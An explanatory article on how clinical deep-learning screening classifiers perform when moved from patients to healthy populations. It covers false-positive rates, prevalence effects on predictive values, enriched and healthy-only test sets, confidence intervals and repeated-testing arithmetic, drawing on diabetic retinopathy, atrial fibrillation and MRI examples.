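# Clinical deep-learning screening classifiers tested on healthy populations: false positives, prevalence and skewed test sets

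## What changes when a classifier moves from patients to healthy people?

A clinical classifier is a program that uses data from a person, such as a photograph of the retina or a tracing of the heartbeat, to classify that person as probably having a disease or probably not having it. Many recent classifiers are deep neural networks trained on labelled examples, often from hospitals and specialist clinics, where a large share of the people are ill. A health service may then want to use the same program to screen people who feel well, almost none of whom have the disease. Nearly all the errors in that setting are false positives, which are positive results in people who do not have the disease.

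### From a recording to a result

A neural network takes numbers as input, such as the brightness values in a digital photograph, the heart voltages in an electrocardiogram (ECG) or the sound pressures recorded by a microphone on the chest. These numbers pass through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, transforms the sums and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer produces the score, a single number usually between 0 and 1. During training, a computer compares each example's score with its label and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference, repeating this many thousands of times.

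*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. It analyses four photographs, two of each eye. Separate detectors, most of them neural networks, pick out haemorrhages, fatty deposits and other known signs of the disease, and a further algorithm combines their outputs into one output for each person.

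A classifier's score counts as positive if it is above a chosen threshold and negative otherwise, so a score of 0.62 is positive at a threshold of 0.5 and negative at 0.7. Lowering the threshold catches more of the people who are ill but also flags more of those who are not. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that where to set the threshold is a medical question. In their example, a model estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and clinicians often use a threshold of 10 percent to decide on more extensive surgery, which means accepting up to nine such operations on benign tumours for each one on a cancer. In the IDx-DR trial, the threshold was set beforehand, and an outside company locked the whole system so that the sponsor could not adjust it once results came in.

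### The two-by-two table

To find out how often a classifier's results are right, a study needs to check every participant with a second, more trustworthy procedure, called the reference standard. This may be a biopsy, a laboratory test, a later examination or expert judgement. For IDx-DR, three experienced readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded a separate set of wide-angle photographs and decided each case by majority.

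Comparing the classifier's result with the reference standard gives four possible outcomes. Among people with the disease, a positive result is a true positive and a negative result is a false negative. Among people without the disease, a positive result is a false positive and a negative result is a true negative. Suppose a test is positive for 90 percent of people with a disease and negative for 95 percent of people without it, and a clinic uses it on 10,000 patients, 30 percent of whom have the disease.

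| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 2,700 true positives | 350 false positives | 3,050 |
| Negative result | 300 false negatives | 6,650 true negatives | 6,950 |
| Total | 3,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |

All the basic measures of performance are fractions of these counts.

| Measure | Meaning | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | share of the people tested who have the disease | 3,000 / 10,000 = 30% |
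| Sensitivity | share of people with the disease whom the test calls positive | 2,700 / 3,000 = 90% |
| Specificity | share of people without the disease whom the test calls negative | 6,650 / 7,000 = 95% |
| False-positive rate | share of people without the disease whom the test calls positive | 350 / 7,000 = 5% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | share of positive results that are correct | 2,700 / 3,050 = 88.5% |
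| Negative predictive value (NPV) | share of negative results that are correct | 6,650 / 6,950 = 95.7% |
| Accuracy | share of all results that are correct | 9,350 / 10,000 = 93.5% |

The false-positive rate is the share of healthy patients who test positive, and it is easily mistaken for the share of positive results that are wrong. Here the first is 5 percent and the second is 11.5 percent (350 of 3,050). The gap between them can become very large.

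Sensitivity, specificity and the false-positive rate each use a single column of the first table, so doubling the number of healthy people in the study would not change sensitivity. PPV and NPV each use a row, which includes both columns, so they depend on how many people with and without the disease the clinic tested. The PPV of 88.5 percent therefore applies to this test in this clinic, and the same test has a far lower PPV where the disease is rare.

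The same arithmetic applies to the IDx-DR trial. Of the 819 participants the team could fully analyse, 198 had more than mild retinopathy. The system flagged 173 of them and cleared 556 of the 621 others, so it missed 25 cases and produced 65 false positives. At this prevalence of 24 percent, the PPV was about 73 percent and the NPV about 96 percent. By contrast, *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, a systematic review of programs that classify recordings of children's breathing, found that many tests were reported with too few figures to work out the true and false positives and negatives. This matters because a single performance figure can depend as much on the mix of people in the test set as on the quality of the classifier.

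### The ROC curve

Sensitivity and specificity describe a classifier at one threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity (vertical axis) against the false-positive rate (horizontal axis) at every possible threshold. At the strictest threshold, the classifier labels nobody positive and the curve is in the bottom left corner. As the threshold falls, the curve rises towards the top right corner, where the classifier labels everybody positive. The hypothetical test in the clinic is one point on such a curve, at a false-positive rate of 0.05 and a sensitivity of 0.90.

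The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, summarizes the curve in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. The clinic's patients form 21 million such pairs (3,000 times 7,000), and the AUROC is the share in which the ill person scores higher, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means the scores do not separate the groups, and 1 means they separate them perfectly.

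The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted probability by 100 would leave it unchanged, although even a woman at extreme risk of cancer would then fall below any sensible threshold for surgery. The division would ruin calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

Van Calster and colleagues argue that AUROC properly measures how well a model's scores separate two groups, whether the disease is rare or common. They disagree with several researchers who have called it misleading for rare diseases because it hides how hard it is to get both good sensitivity and good PPV. They also argue that no AUROC is high enough to show that a model is useful. This second point matters more in practice for screening, because an AUROC includes neither a threshold nor a prevalence, so nobody can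 work out from it how many healthy people a programme will call back.

### Diagnosis and screening

Doctors usually order a diagnostic test to find the cause of a symptom, such as chest pain or failing sight. In screening, the health service invites people who have not reported any symptoms. *Screening programmes* (2020), a guide from the World Health Organization (WHO), compares the process to a sieve that roughly separates people who probably have a condition from people who probably do not. It quotes the definition Wilson and Jungner wrote for WHO in 1968, according to which a screening test "is not intended to be diagnostic". Screening also differs from what WHO calls early diagnosis, which tries to find disease as soon as possible in people who already have symptoms.

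The difference between a screening test and a diagnostic one is subtle, as the Association of Faculties of Medicine of Canada notes in *Chapter 9 Screening* of its public-health primer, and it depends more on the person tested than on the device. People who come for screening have no symptoms and, as far as anyone knows, an average risk. The IDx-DR trial falls somewhere between the two. It took place in primary care and excluded people with persistent visual symptoms or a known history of serious retinal disease, but every participant had diabetes, and almost a quarter turned out to have the eye disease that IDx-DR detects. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports a later trial of an improved version, in which the prevalence was 29.0 percent, close to that in the hypothetical clinic above. A study can therefore be described as "screening" even when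 the disease is common among its participants.

The next step after a positive result also differs. In a clinic, the doctor weighs the result together with the symptoms and the examination, and it may lead directly to treatment. After screening, it leads to more tests to find out which positives are real. Some programmes choose a low threshold to miss few cases, and rely on a second test with high specificity to remove the false positives. This is sensible as long as the second test is safe and available to everyone who needs it. According to WHO, a colonoscopy can perforate the bowel, anxiety and sleep problems after a false positive can last three years or longer, and the extra investigations can lengthen the wait for patients with symptoms. Since most people in a screening programme do not have the disease, more of them can suffer these harms than can gain from early treatment.

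### Why test sets contain so many sick people

Developers often test screening classifiers on an enriched test set, which has a larger share of diseased people than the population to be screened. They have two good reasons for this, although the obvious way to learn how a classifier performs in screening is to try it on the people the programme would invite.

First, cases are rare in a healthy population. A study can estimate sensitivity only from people who have the disease, and it needs enough of them. The IDx-DR trial's statisticians calculated that they needed 149. At a prevalence of 0.5 percent, finding that many would mean enrolling about 30,000 people. In *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance on software that marks suspicious areas in medical images for a clinician, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts that a test under real conditions may be impractical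 when prevalence is very low. It allows a collection of past cases, enriched with diseased ones, as a possible substitute.

The other reason is the cost of labels. Every participant must be tested with the reference standard, and Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, attribute the shortage of labelled data largely to the cost of expert annotation and laboratory tests. A team that can pay for 1,000 biopsies or expert readings learns little about sensitivity if 995 come back normal.

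Even the IDx-DR trial used enrichment, though the disease it screened for is fairly common. Midway through, the team began to seek out people with poorly controlled blood sugar, who are more likely to have retinopathy. Of the 319 analysed participants recruited this way, 32 percent had the disease, compared with 19 percent of the other 500. But the new rule also brought in 218 people without the disease, who were not typical of people with diabetes and healthy eyes. The investigators had planned a correction for this, which raised specificity from the observed 89.5 percent to 90.7 percent. They could make this small correction because they had recorded which rule each participant entered under. Image collections from hospital archives may lack such a record.

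Enrichment also affects clinicians who read the images with the software's help. FDA warns that readers are likely to perform differently in an enriched study than in practice, because they see disease much more often. A network with a locked threshold normally scores each image separately, so a higher proportion of abnormal images does not by itself change its sensitivity or specificity.

### Three changes that can arrive together

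Moving a classifier from patients to healthy people can change three things, which Castro and colleagues distinguish using three variables. Let *Y* be whether a person has the disease, *Z* the actual state of that person's body, and *X* the image or recording. The disease alters the body, and the machine records the body, so the chain runs from *Y* to *Z* to *X*. Each part of this chain can change while the others stay the same.

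Fewer people may be ill. If diseased and healthy people each look the same as before, only the distribution of disease status, P(*Y*), changes. This is prevalence shift in the strict sense. Sensitivity and specificity stay the same, while PPV and NPV change. Selecting people by disease status has the same effect, whether through hospital admission or through a developer balancing the two groups in a data set.

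People with the disease, and people without it, may also differ between hospital and screening populations. This is a change in P(*Z* | *Y*), the state of the body given the disease status. Hospital patients with the disease may have it at an advanced stage, whereas screening finds early disease, and hospital patients without it often have another condition. These differences can change the classifier's sensitivity or specificity, which is known as a spectrum effect.

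The data may also be recorded differently, which changes P(*X* | *Z*). A new scanner, camera or protocol yields a different image of the same body, so the score can shift even though the person hasn't changed. The later retinal trial, for example, involved a system that its developers had adapted to a cheaper handheld camera with lower contrast and a smaller field of view.

In practice, the effects of these changes are hard to separate. IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87 percent in primary care, whereas an almost identical version had reached 97 percent on a laboratory data set. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the drop to several likely causes, including photographs taken by clinic staff with four hours of training and a recruitment method that left less room to select favourable cases. The reference standard was also stricter, because its photographs covered more than twice as much of the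 retina as the system's did. The trial could not show how much each cause contributed.

Which fix might work depends on the type of change. According to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), methods that effectively counter a change in image acquisition fail when the change is in prevalence. A hospital whose classifier produces more false positives after a move to screening could therefore adjust for its new camera and still have the problem, if the cause is the change in prevalence.

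## What can a test set with no sick people show?

A healthy-only test set is the opposite extreme from an enriched one, because as far as anyone knows, nobody in it has the target disease. A team can't use it to learn about the cases a classifier would miss, but can use it to estimate how many false positives to expect. If 5 people in every 1,000 have the disease, all the false positives come from the other 995, so the estimate doesn't require finding any cases.

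### What is left of the two-by-two table

Suppose a classifier flags 50 of the 1,000 people in a healthy-only test set. The disease column of the two-by-two table is empty, and the healthy column contains 50 false positives and 950 true negatives.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 950 / 1,000 | 95% |
| False-positive rate | 50 / 1,000 | 5% |
| Accuracy | (0 + 950) / 1,000 | 95% |
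| Sensitivity | 0 / 0 | undefined |
| AUROC | no pairs of an ill and a healthy person | undefined |
| PPV | 0 / 50 | 0% |
| NPV | 950 / 950 | 100% |

Accuracy equals specificity because every correct result is a true negative. PPV and NPV look like findings, but almost any classifier would get the same values. Every positive result is wrong, so PPV is 0 percent whether the classifier flags one person or 999. Every negative result is right, so NPV is 100 percent. (A classifier that flags nobody has no PPV at all, since there are no positive results to divide by.)

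Measures that combine several counts can't make up for the missing sick people either. Butkuvienė, Petrėnas and colleagues (2021), in *Considerations on Performance Evaluation of Atrial Fibrillation Detectors*, recommend the Matthews correlation coefficient for programs that detect this heart-rhythm disorder, because it is high only when a program classifies both groups well. Its formula divides by a product that includes the number of sick people, which is zero here, so the coefficient is undefined too.

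One published example comes from a brain-imaging study, *Patterns of risk* (Popovic, Wertz and colleagues, 2023). The team trained a linear support vector machine on MRI scans of 14 men with paedophilia who had sexually abused children and 15 healthy men. This type of classifier is much simpler than a neural network. It multiplies each measurement of the brain's nerve fibres by a weight, adds up the products and classifies the person by whether the total is above or below zero. It correctly identified 9 of the 14 offenders and 13 of the 15 healthy men. The team then applied it to 53 healthy people from another study and it classified 50 correctly, a specificity of 94.3 percent.

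For those 53 people, the results table gives a PPV of 0.0 and an NPV of 100.0, with dashes for sensitivity, balanced accuracy and AUROC. Because the sample had no offenders, every positive result was false and every negative result was true, so the PPV and NPV don't show whether the classifier performed badly or well. Popovic and colleagues used the main sample's sensitivity and specificity to estimate a PPV of 5 percent for a population in which 1 percent are offenders.

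### A classifier that flags nobody

A program that labelled every scan "healthy" would have classified all 53 outside controls correctly, three more than the trained classifier did, but it would miss every sick person. Raising any classifier's threshold makes it label more scans healthy. A team could set the threshold just above the scores of 99 percent of its healthy participants and then report a specificity of 99 percent, a figure guaranteed by the choice of threshold.

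The team therefore needs to fix the threshold before it sees the test scores, as the IDx-DR investigators did, and to report the sensitivity at that threshold from a data set that includes cases. In the MRI study, the threshold of zero was part of the method, and the sensitivity in the main sample was 64.3 percent. Together, the figures describe a classifier that misses about a third of offenders and flags about one healthy person in 18. However, the two rates don't come from exactly the same model. The sensitivity comes from cross-validation, in which a computer repeatedly trains a model on most of the sample and tests it on the people left out, while the false-positive rate comes from testing the final model on the 53 outside controls.

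### Eighteen recordings of normal rhythm

In atrial fibrillation, the heart's upper chambers lose their regular beat. The time between heartbeats becomes irregular, and the small P wave that normally precedes each beat disappears from the ECG. Episodes often come and go without symptoms, so a program that searches long recordings for them could help with screening.

Andersen, Peimankar and Puthusserypady (2019), in *A Deep Learning Approach for Real-Time Detection of Atrial Fibrillation*, built a network that classifies short segments of heartbeat data as fibrillation or normal rhythm, using only the intervals between beats. Convolutional layers pick out local patterns, and a recurrent layer carries information along the sequence. The team used three public databases, whose sizes Murat, Sadak and colleagues (2021) list in *Review of Deep Learning-Based Atrial Fibrillation Detection Studies*.

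| Database | Recordings | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with fibrillation | 23 | 98.98% | 96.95% |
| Mixed arrhythmias | 48 | 98.96% | 86.04% |
| Normal rhythm | 18 | does not exist | 95.01% |

(The abstract of the original paper swaps the sensitivity and specificity for the mixed database.)

Specificity was slightly lower in people with normal rhythm than in the patients. The patients' figure comes from cross-validation on the database used for training, whereas the network was not trained on the other two databases. Kumar (2021), in *Designing and Evaluating Mobile Health Technology for Ambulatory Monitoring*, a thesis from the Technical University of Denmark, attributes the errors on normal rhythm to noise in recordings of people going about their day. Specificity was much lower on the mixed database because the network misclassified other irregular rhythms as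 fibrillation. If the team had tested the network only on the 18 normal recordings, they would have expected it to flag 5 percent of segments without fibrillation, but the rate among people with other arrhythmias was 14 percent.

Many other teams have used the same 18 recordings. *A Real-Time Atrial Fibrillation Detection Algorithm* lists three older, hand-designed detectors with specificities between 98.28 and 99.7 percent on them. It gives "NA" for sensitivity, PPV and accuracy, although accuracy equals specificity when no recording contains fibrillation. For two of the detectors, it also lists results on these recordings combined with the fibrillation database, but it gives a combined PPV for only one. That detector's sensitivity stayed at 96.9 percent and its specificity at 98.3 percent, but its PPV fell from 97.6 percent on the fibrillation database alone to 92.3 percent on the combined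 set. Combining the recordings makes PPV computable, but its value then depends on how many healthy recordings the team adds.

### From a percentage to alarms per day

Even with a specificity of 95 percent, the network would produce many false positives a day in a healthy person, because it classifies thousands of segments. According to *Automatic online detection of atrial fibrillation based on symbolic dynamics*, the 18 recordings last about 24 hours each and contain 1,729,523 heartbeats, or about 96,000 per person. A similar network built by Kumar, which used segments of 30 intervals, wrongly flagged 5.56 percent of the segments from these people.

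If segments are 30 intervals long and don't overlap, each person has about 3,200 segments a day. Andersen and colleagues' false-positive rate of 4.99 percent would produce about 160 false alarms per person per day, or one every nine minutes, and the rate of Kumar's network would produce about 178. With segments of 100 intervals, a rate of 4.99 percent would produce about 48. A clinic therefore needs to know the segment length to interpret a false-positive rate per segment.

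Neighbouring flagged segments can also merge into one longer episode, which changes the count. Butkuvienė and colleagues describe a recording with 8 real episodes in which a detector reported 518, even though it correctly classified 98.0 percent of the beats without fibrillation.

Kumar's network had a similar problem when 17 heart patients wore a recorder in daily life (Kumar, Puthusserypady and colleagues, 2023, *An investigation of the contextual distribution of false positives*). It flagged between 65 and 565 stretches of the recording per person per day. An engineer and two cardiologists reviewed all 41,648 and confirmed only 747 as true fibrillation. Nearly 62 percent of the flagged stretches lasted 50 seconds or less, and 99.9 percent of these were false. Many coincided with a change of activity or posture, or with a sudden movement.

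A newer system does far better, though its specificity still depends on the unit of counting. Sedha, Lipponen and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks for Automatic Atrial Fibrillation Detection Using Long-Term Ambulatory Electrocardiography*, tested a deep network on 1,039 hospital recordings lasting 24 to 48 hours. The network reads the ECG signal itself, and the system discards any detection shorter than 30 seconds. It wrongly flagged about one hour out of some 22,000 hours without fibrillation or the related atrial flutter, a specificity above 99.99 percent. Counted by recording, it wrongly flagged 11 of 897, a specificity of 98.77 percent. A screening programme needs the per-recording figure because it calls back people rather than hours.

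Efforts to reduce false alarms also show why results from healthy people should be reported alongside sensitivity. *Deepaware* (Kumar, Peimankar and colleagues, 2022) combined an interval-based network with a check for P waves and, where a recorder supplied the data, for changes in the wearer's activity. Kumar's thesis reports the effect on the public databases, which lack activity data. The false-positive rate on the 18 normal recordings fell from 4.47 to 1.53 percent, while sensitivity on the mixed-arrhythmia database fell from 97.7 to 93.1 percent. The reduction in false positives may well be worth the lost sensitivity, but testing on the normal recordings alone would not have revealed that loss.

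### How many healthy people are enough?

A specificity from 53 people is an estimate, and a different 53 would probably have given a different one. An exact binomial interval expresses this uncertainty. If the true false-positive rate is *p* and the results are independent, the probability of exactly *k* false positives among *n* people is

P(*k*) = C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*),

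where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of *n*. For 3 false positives among 53 people, the lower end of the 95 percent interval is the value of *p* at which 3 or more would occur only 2.5 percent of the time. The upper end is the value at which 3 or fewer would occur only 2.5 percent of the time. These limits are 1.2 and 15.7 percent, so the specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 84 to 99 percent.

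If 100,000 healthy people were screened, that range would mean between 1,200 and 15,700 false positives. The main sample's intervals are even wider, at 60 to 98 percent for specificity (13 of 15) and 35 to 87 percent for sensitivity (9 of 14). Specificity was 86.7 percent in the main sample and 94.3 percent outside it, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

| False positives | Observed rate | 95% interval for the true rate |
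|---|---|---|
| 3 of 53 people | 5.7% | 1.2% to 15.7% |
| 11 of 897 recordings | 1.2% | 0.6% to 2.2% |
| 10 of 1,000 people | 1.0% | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| 100 of 10,000 people | 1.0% | 0.8% to 1.2% |

If a test produces no false positives at all, the observed rate is zero, but the true rate need not be. The chance of seeing none among *n* people is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. No false positives among 300 people leaves room for a true rate of up to 1 percent, and to get the limit down to 0.1 percent a team would need a clean result in about 3,000 people. (The rule gives a one-sided limit. The upper end of a two-sided interval is closer to 3.7/*n*.)

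### Thousands of segments from ten people

These formulas assume that the results are independent, but segments from one person are not, because the same heart, skin contact and movement habits affect all of them. Kumar recorded ten healthy people for a day each and obtained 45,669 windows of heartbeat intervals. The interval-based network's false-positive rate ranged from 2.9 to 19.1 percent across the ten people.

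Treating all the windows as independent gives an overall rate of 10.2 percent, with an interval of 9.9 to 10.5 percent. That interval is too narrow for predicting the rate in new people, because the study sampled only ten people. Taking one rate per person gives an average of 9.6 percent and an interval of 5.7 to 13.4 percent, about 14 times as wide.

The design effect measures how much such clustering inflates the variance of the estimate. With about *m* segments per person and a correlation of *ρ* between results from the same person, it is

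1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*.

In Kumar's data, *m* is about 4,570, so a correlation of 0.034 makes the variance about 155 times as large. The 45,669 windows therefore contain about as much information on new people as 300 independent windows.

The 18 normal recordings have the same limitation. If their segments were treated as independent, the margin of error around Andersen and colleagues' 95.01 percent would be about 0.2 percentage points. If the 18 people differed as much as Kumar's ten did, it would be about 2.7 points. Recruiting more people would reduce this margin, but recording the same people for longer would hardly change it.

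### False positives over repeated tests

Screening programmes usually invite people more than once. If a healthy person has a false-positive rate of *f* at each test and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in *k* tests is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

With a false-positive rate of 5 percent per test, 40 percent of healthy people would have at least one false positive over ten tests. The 1.2 percent per recording in Sedha and colleagues' study would reach about 12 percent over ten recordings. Continuous monitoring needs much lower error rates because it involves so many tests. By the same formula, with 3,200 independent segments a day, a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 per segment would still flag 27 percent of healthy people every day.

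It is again doubtful that repeated tests on the same person are independent. Someone with an unusual but harmless feature, such as frequent extra heartbeats, may test positive every time, while most others never do. The table below covers 1,000 healthy people tested ten times each, with an average false-positive rate of 5 percent in every row.

| Who tests positive | People with at least one false positive | Total false positives |
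|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the same 5% chance each time | 401 | 500 |
| 40 people test positive every time, the others about 1% of the time | 135 | 500 |
| The same 50 people test positive every time | 50 | 500 |

If every positive result leads to a follow-up examination, the number of examinations is the same in all three rows, but the number of people who receive an alarming letter differs eightfold. A test set with one recording per person cannot distinguish between these possibilities. A team has to test the same healthy people again to do that, preferably at the interval the programme will use.

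### Who counts as healthy?

A false-positive rate also depends on how the team chose its healthy people. Some studies recruit volunteers and exclude anyone with a relevant complaint. The 53 outside controls in the MRI study were healthier than most populations, with no medication, psychiatric or neurological disorders, history of head injury, or alcohol or drug abuse. They were also 24 years old on average, compared with 44 for the controls in the main sample. Popovic and colleagues describe how the nerve-fibre measurements change with age, each rising or falling until some point between the late 20s and the 40s and then reversing. The specificity of 94.3 percent may therefore not apply to older people. The same MRI unit made all the scans, so the result also doesn't show how well the classifier works with a different scanner.

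In other data sets, the healthy people are screened negatives, whose recordings or examinations showed no sign of the disease. *Accurate detection of atrial fibrillation events with R-R intervals from ECG signals* describes its 18 people with normal rhythm as having no significant signs of arrhythmia. Screening makes hidden cases less likely, but it can also remove healthy people with odd-looking recordings. In simulated ECGs, Butkuvienė and colleagues found that the accuracy of both an interval-based detector and a deep-learning detector dropped rapidly as premature beats became more frequent. A false-positive rate measured on people with especially clean recordings may therefore be lower than the rate among other healthy people.

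The largest and cheapest healthy groups consist of people with no recorded diagnosis. Some of them have the disease without knowing it, especially when it is as intermittent and symptomless as atrial fibrillation. When the classifier correctly flags one of these people, the study counts the result as a false positive. If *u* is the share of undiagnosed cases in the group, *s* the classifier's sensitivity to them and *f* its true false-positive rate, the apparent rate is

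(1 − *u*) × *f* + *u* × *s*.

Suppose a classifier has a true false-positive rate of 1 percent and a sensitivity of 80 percent, and 0.5 percent of the test group have undiagnosed disease. Among 100,000 supposedly healthy people, 500 are ill, and the classifier flags 400 of them. It also flags 995 of the 99,500 who are well. The study then reports 1,395 false positives, an apparent rate of 1.4 percent, although 29 percent of the people flagged have the disease.

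The distortion matters most for classifiers with low false-positive rates. With the same hidden cases, a true rate of 5 percent would appear as 5.4 percent, but a true rate of 0.1 percent would appear as 0.5 percent, five times too high. Even a perfect classifier would appear to have a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent, because it would flag every hidden case. A larger test set does not help, since the share of hidden cases stays the same and the interval narrows around the wrong value. A team that knows *u* and *s* from elsewhere can solve the equation for *f*, but when the true rate is low, a small error in either one changes the answer greatly. It is safer to examine the people the classifier flags, as Kumar's cardiologists did with the flagged stretches of ECG, and find out which are ill.

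## How do accuracy and predictive values change when only prevalence changes?

A health service can calculate the PPV to expect in any population from the false-positive rate in healthy people, the sensitivity in patients, and the population's prevalence, provided both rates stay the same. They do under prevalence shift in the strict sense, which has a large effect on PPV.

### Predictive values from Bayes' theorem

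Bayes' theorem converts sensitivity, the probability of a positive result given the disease, into PPV, the probability of the disease given a positive result. Let *π* be the prevalence, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate. Of all the people tested, a share *πs* are ill and test positive, and a share (1 − *π*)*f* are healthy and test positive. PPV is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

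PPV = *πs* / (*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

The same reasoning for negative results gives

NPV = (1 − *π*)(1 − *f*) / ((1 − *π*)(1 − *f*) + *π*(1 − *s*)).

The hypothetical test had a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent in the clinic, where 30 percent of patients had the disease and the PPV was 88.5 percent. Suppose a screening programme now uses it on 10,000 people, of whom 50 (0.5 percent) are ill. The test finds 45 of them. It also flags about 498 of the 9,950 healthy people, the same 5 percent rate as in the clinic. Only 45 of the 543 positive results are correct, so the PPV is 8.3 percent. The PPV falls because there are now 199 healthy people for every ill one, compared with just over two in the clinic.

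| Prevalence | True positives per 10,000 | False positives per 10,000 | PPV | NPV | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,700 | 350 | 88.5% | 95.7% | 93.5% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 66.7% | 98.8% | 94.5% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 48.6% | 99.4% | 94.8% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15.4% | 99.9% | 95.0% |
| 0.5% | 45 | 498 | 8.3% | 99.95% | 95.0% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 1.8% | 99.99% | 95.0% |

The number of false positives rises only from 350 to 500 down the table. PPV collapses mainly because the true positives disappear.

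NPV rises as the disease gets rarer, so a high NPV at low prevalence is weak evidence that a classifier works well. In the programme with 0.5 percent prevalence, 99.5 percent of people do not have the disease, so a classifier that gave results at random would have an NPV of 99.5 percent.

The calculation is simpler with odds, which are a probability divided by one minus that probability. In this form, Bayes' theorem becomes

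PPV / (1 − PPV) = *π* / (1 − *π*) × *s* / *f*.

The last fraction is the positive likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier an ill person is to test positive than a healthy person. Here it is 90 / 5, or 18, so a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 18 in both the clinic and the programme. In the clinic, the odds rise from 3:7 to 54:7, a probability of 88.5 percent. In the programme, they rise from 1:199 to 18:199, a probability of 8.3 percent. Half the positive results are correct when the odds before the test are 1:18, a prevalence of 5.3 percent. At any lower prevalence, most of this test's positive results are wrong.

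When a disease is rare, PPV depends far more on specificity than on sensitivity. If the hypothetical test found every case in the programme, its PPV would rise only from 8.3 to 9.1 percent. If its false-positive rate fell from 5 to 1 percent instead, its PPV would rise to 31 percent. For half its positive results to be correct at 90 percent sensitivity, it would need a specificity of about 99.5 percent.

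### How accuracy can reverse a ranking

In the same notation, the share of all results that are correct is

Accuracy = *πs* + (1 − *π*)(1 − *f*).

Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by prevalence (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026, *Performance metrics in machine learning*). The two count equally at 50 percent prevalence, but at 1 percent specificity counts 99 times as much as sensitivity, so accuracy depends very little on how many cases a classifier finds.

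A change in prevalence alone can change which of two classifiers looks better. In the table below, model A finds most cases but flags many healthy people, and model B does the opposite. The third row shows a program that calls everyone healthy.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy at 50% prevalence | Accuracy at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 80% | 87.5% | 80.2% |
| Model B | 60% | 99% | 79.5% | 98.6% |
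| Always negative | 0% | 100% | 50.0% | 99.0% |

Model A is more accurate than model B when prevalence is above about 35 percent, and less accurate when it is below. At 1 percent prevalence, the program that labels everyone healthy is more accurate than either model.

Replacing a classifier with "always negative" turns every true positive into an error and every false positive into a correct result. A classifier is therefore more accurate than "always negative" only if it has more true positives than false positives, which means a PPV above 50 percent. Among 10,000 people at 1 percent prevalence, model B has 60 true positives and 99 false positives, so it is less accurate than "always negative". In a similar example from Baygin and colleagues, a screening model that found 80 of 100 cases had an accuracy of 94.9 percent, compared with 99.0 percent for a rule that found none.

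Model A may be the better screening test at 1 percent prevalence, even though model B is more accurate. Among the same 10,000 people, model A finds 35 more cases than model B (95 versus 60) and produces 1,881 more false positives (1,980 versus 99), or about 54 for each extra case. Accuracy gives a missed case and a false positive the same weight, which few doctors would accept when the cancer is treatable and the follow-up test is harmless.

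Van Calster and colleagues recommend measures that make this trade-off explicit, such as net benefit, which is the number of true positives minus a weighted number of false positives. In their ovarian surgery example, operating on one cancer justifies operating on up to nine benign tumours, so each false positive has a weight of 1/9. With that weight, model B scores 49 and model A scores −125. If one extra case were worth 100 false positives, model A would score higher, with 75 against 59 for model B.

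### Which measures depend on prevalence?

The *ESR Essentials* recommendations for radiologists (Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues, 2025) divide performance measures into test-based ones, which don't depend on prevalence, and outcome-based ones, which do. The table shows both kinds for the hypothetical test.

| Measure | Clinic (30%) | Screening (0.5%) | Depends on prevalence? |
|---|---|---|---|
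| Accuracy | 93.5% | 95.0% | yes |
| PPV | 88.5% | 8.3% | yes |
| NPV | 95.7% | 99.95% | yes |
| F1 score | 0.89 | 0.15 | yes |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.85 | 0.26 | yes |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% | no |
| Specificity | 95% | 95% | no |
| Balanced accuracy | 92.5% | 92.5% | no |
| Positive likelihood ratio | 18 | 18 | no |
| Negative likelihood ratio | 0.11 | 0.11 | no |

Balanced accuracy is the unweighted average of sensitivity and specificity. The negative likelihood ratio is the share of ill people who test negative divided by the share of healthy people who do. AUROC also doesn't depend on prevalence, but the area under the precision-recall curve, described below, does.

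The F1 score combines PPV and sensitivity as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Klontzas and colleagues strongly recommend it over accuracy when fewer than 40 percent of patients have the disease, because it leaves out the true negatives that inflate accuracy. Van Calster and colleagues reject it. They hold that a measure should have its best value when a model's probabilities are correct, and that it should either describe statistical performance alone or properly weigh the harms of errors. F1 was the only one of the 32 measures they examined that failed both criteria.

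The Matthews correlation coefficient falls from 0.85 to 0.26 in the table although the test is the same, despite its reputation for coping with rare diseases and Klontzas and colleagues' description of it as robust. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) examined prevalences from 1 in 100 down to 1 in a million. For classifiers that separated the two groups moderately well, the threshold that maximized the Matthews coefficient ranged from 0.53 to 0.99, and the best threshold for F1 changed in nearly the same way. Maximizing either measure would therefore lead a team to choose a very strict threshold for a rare disease, regardless of the harm of missing cases.

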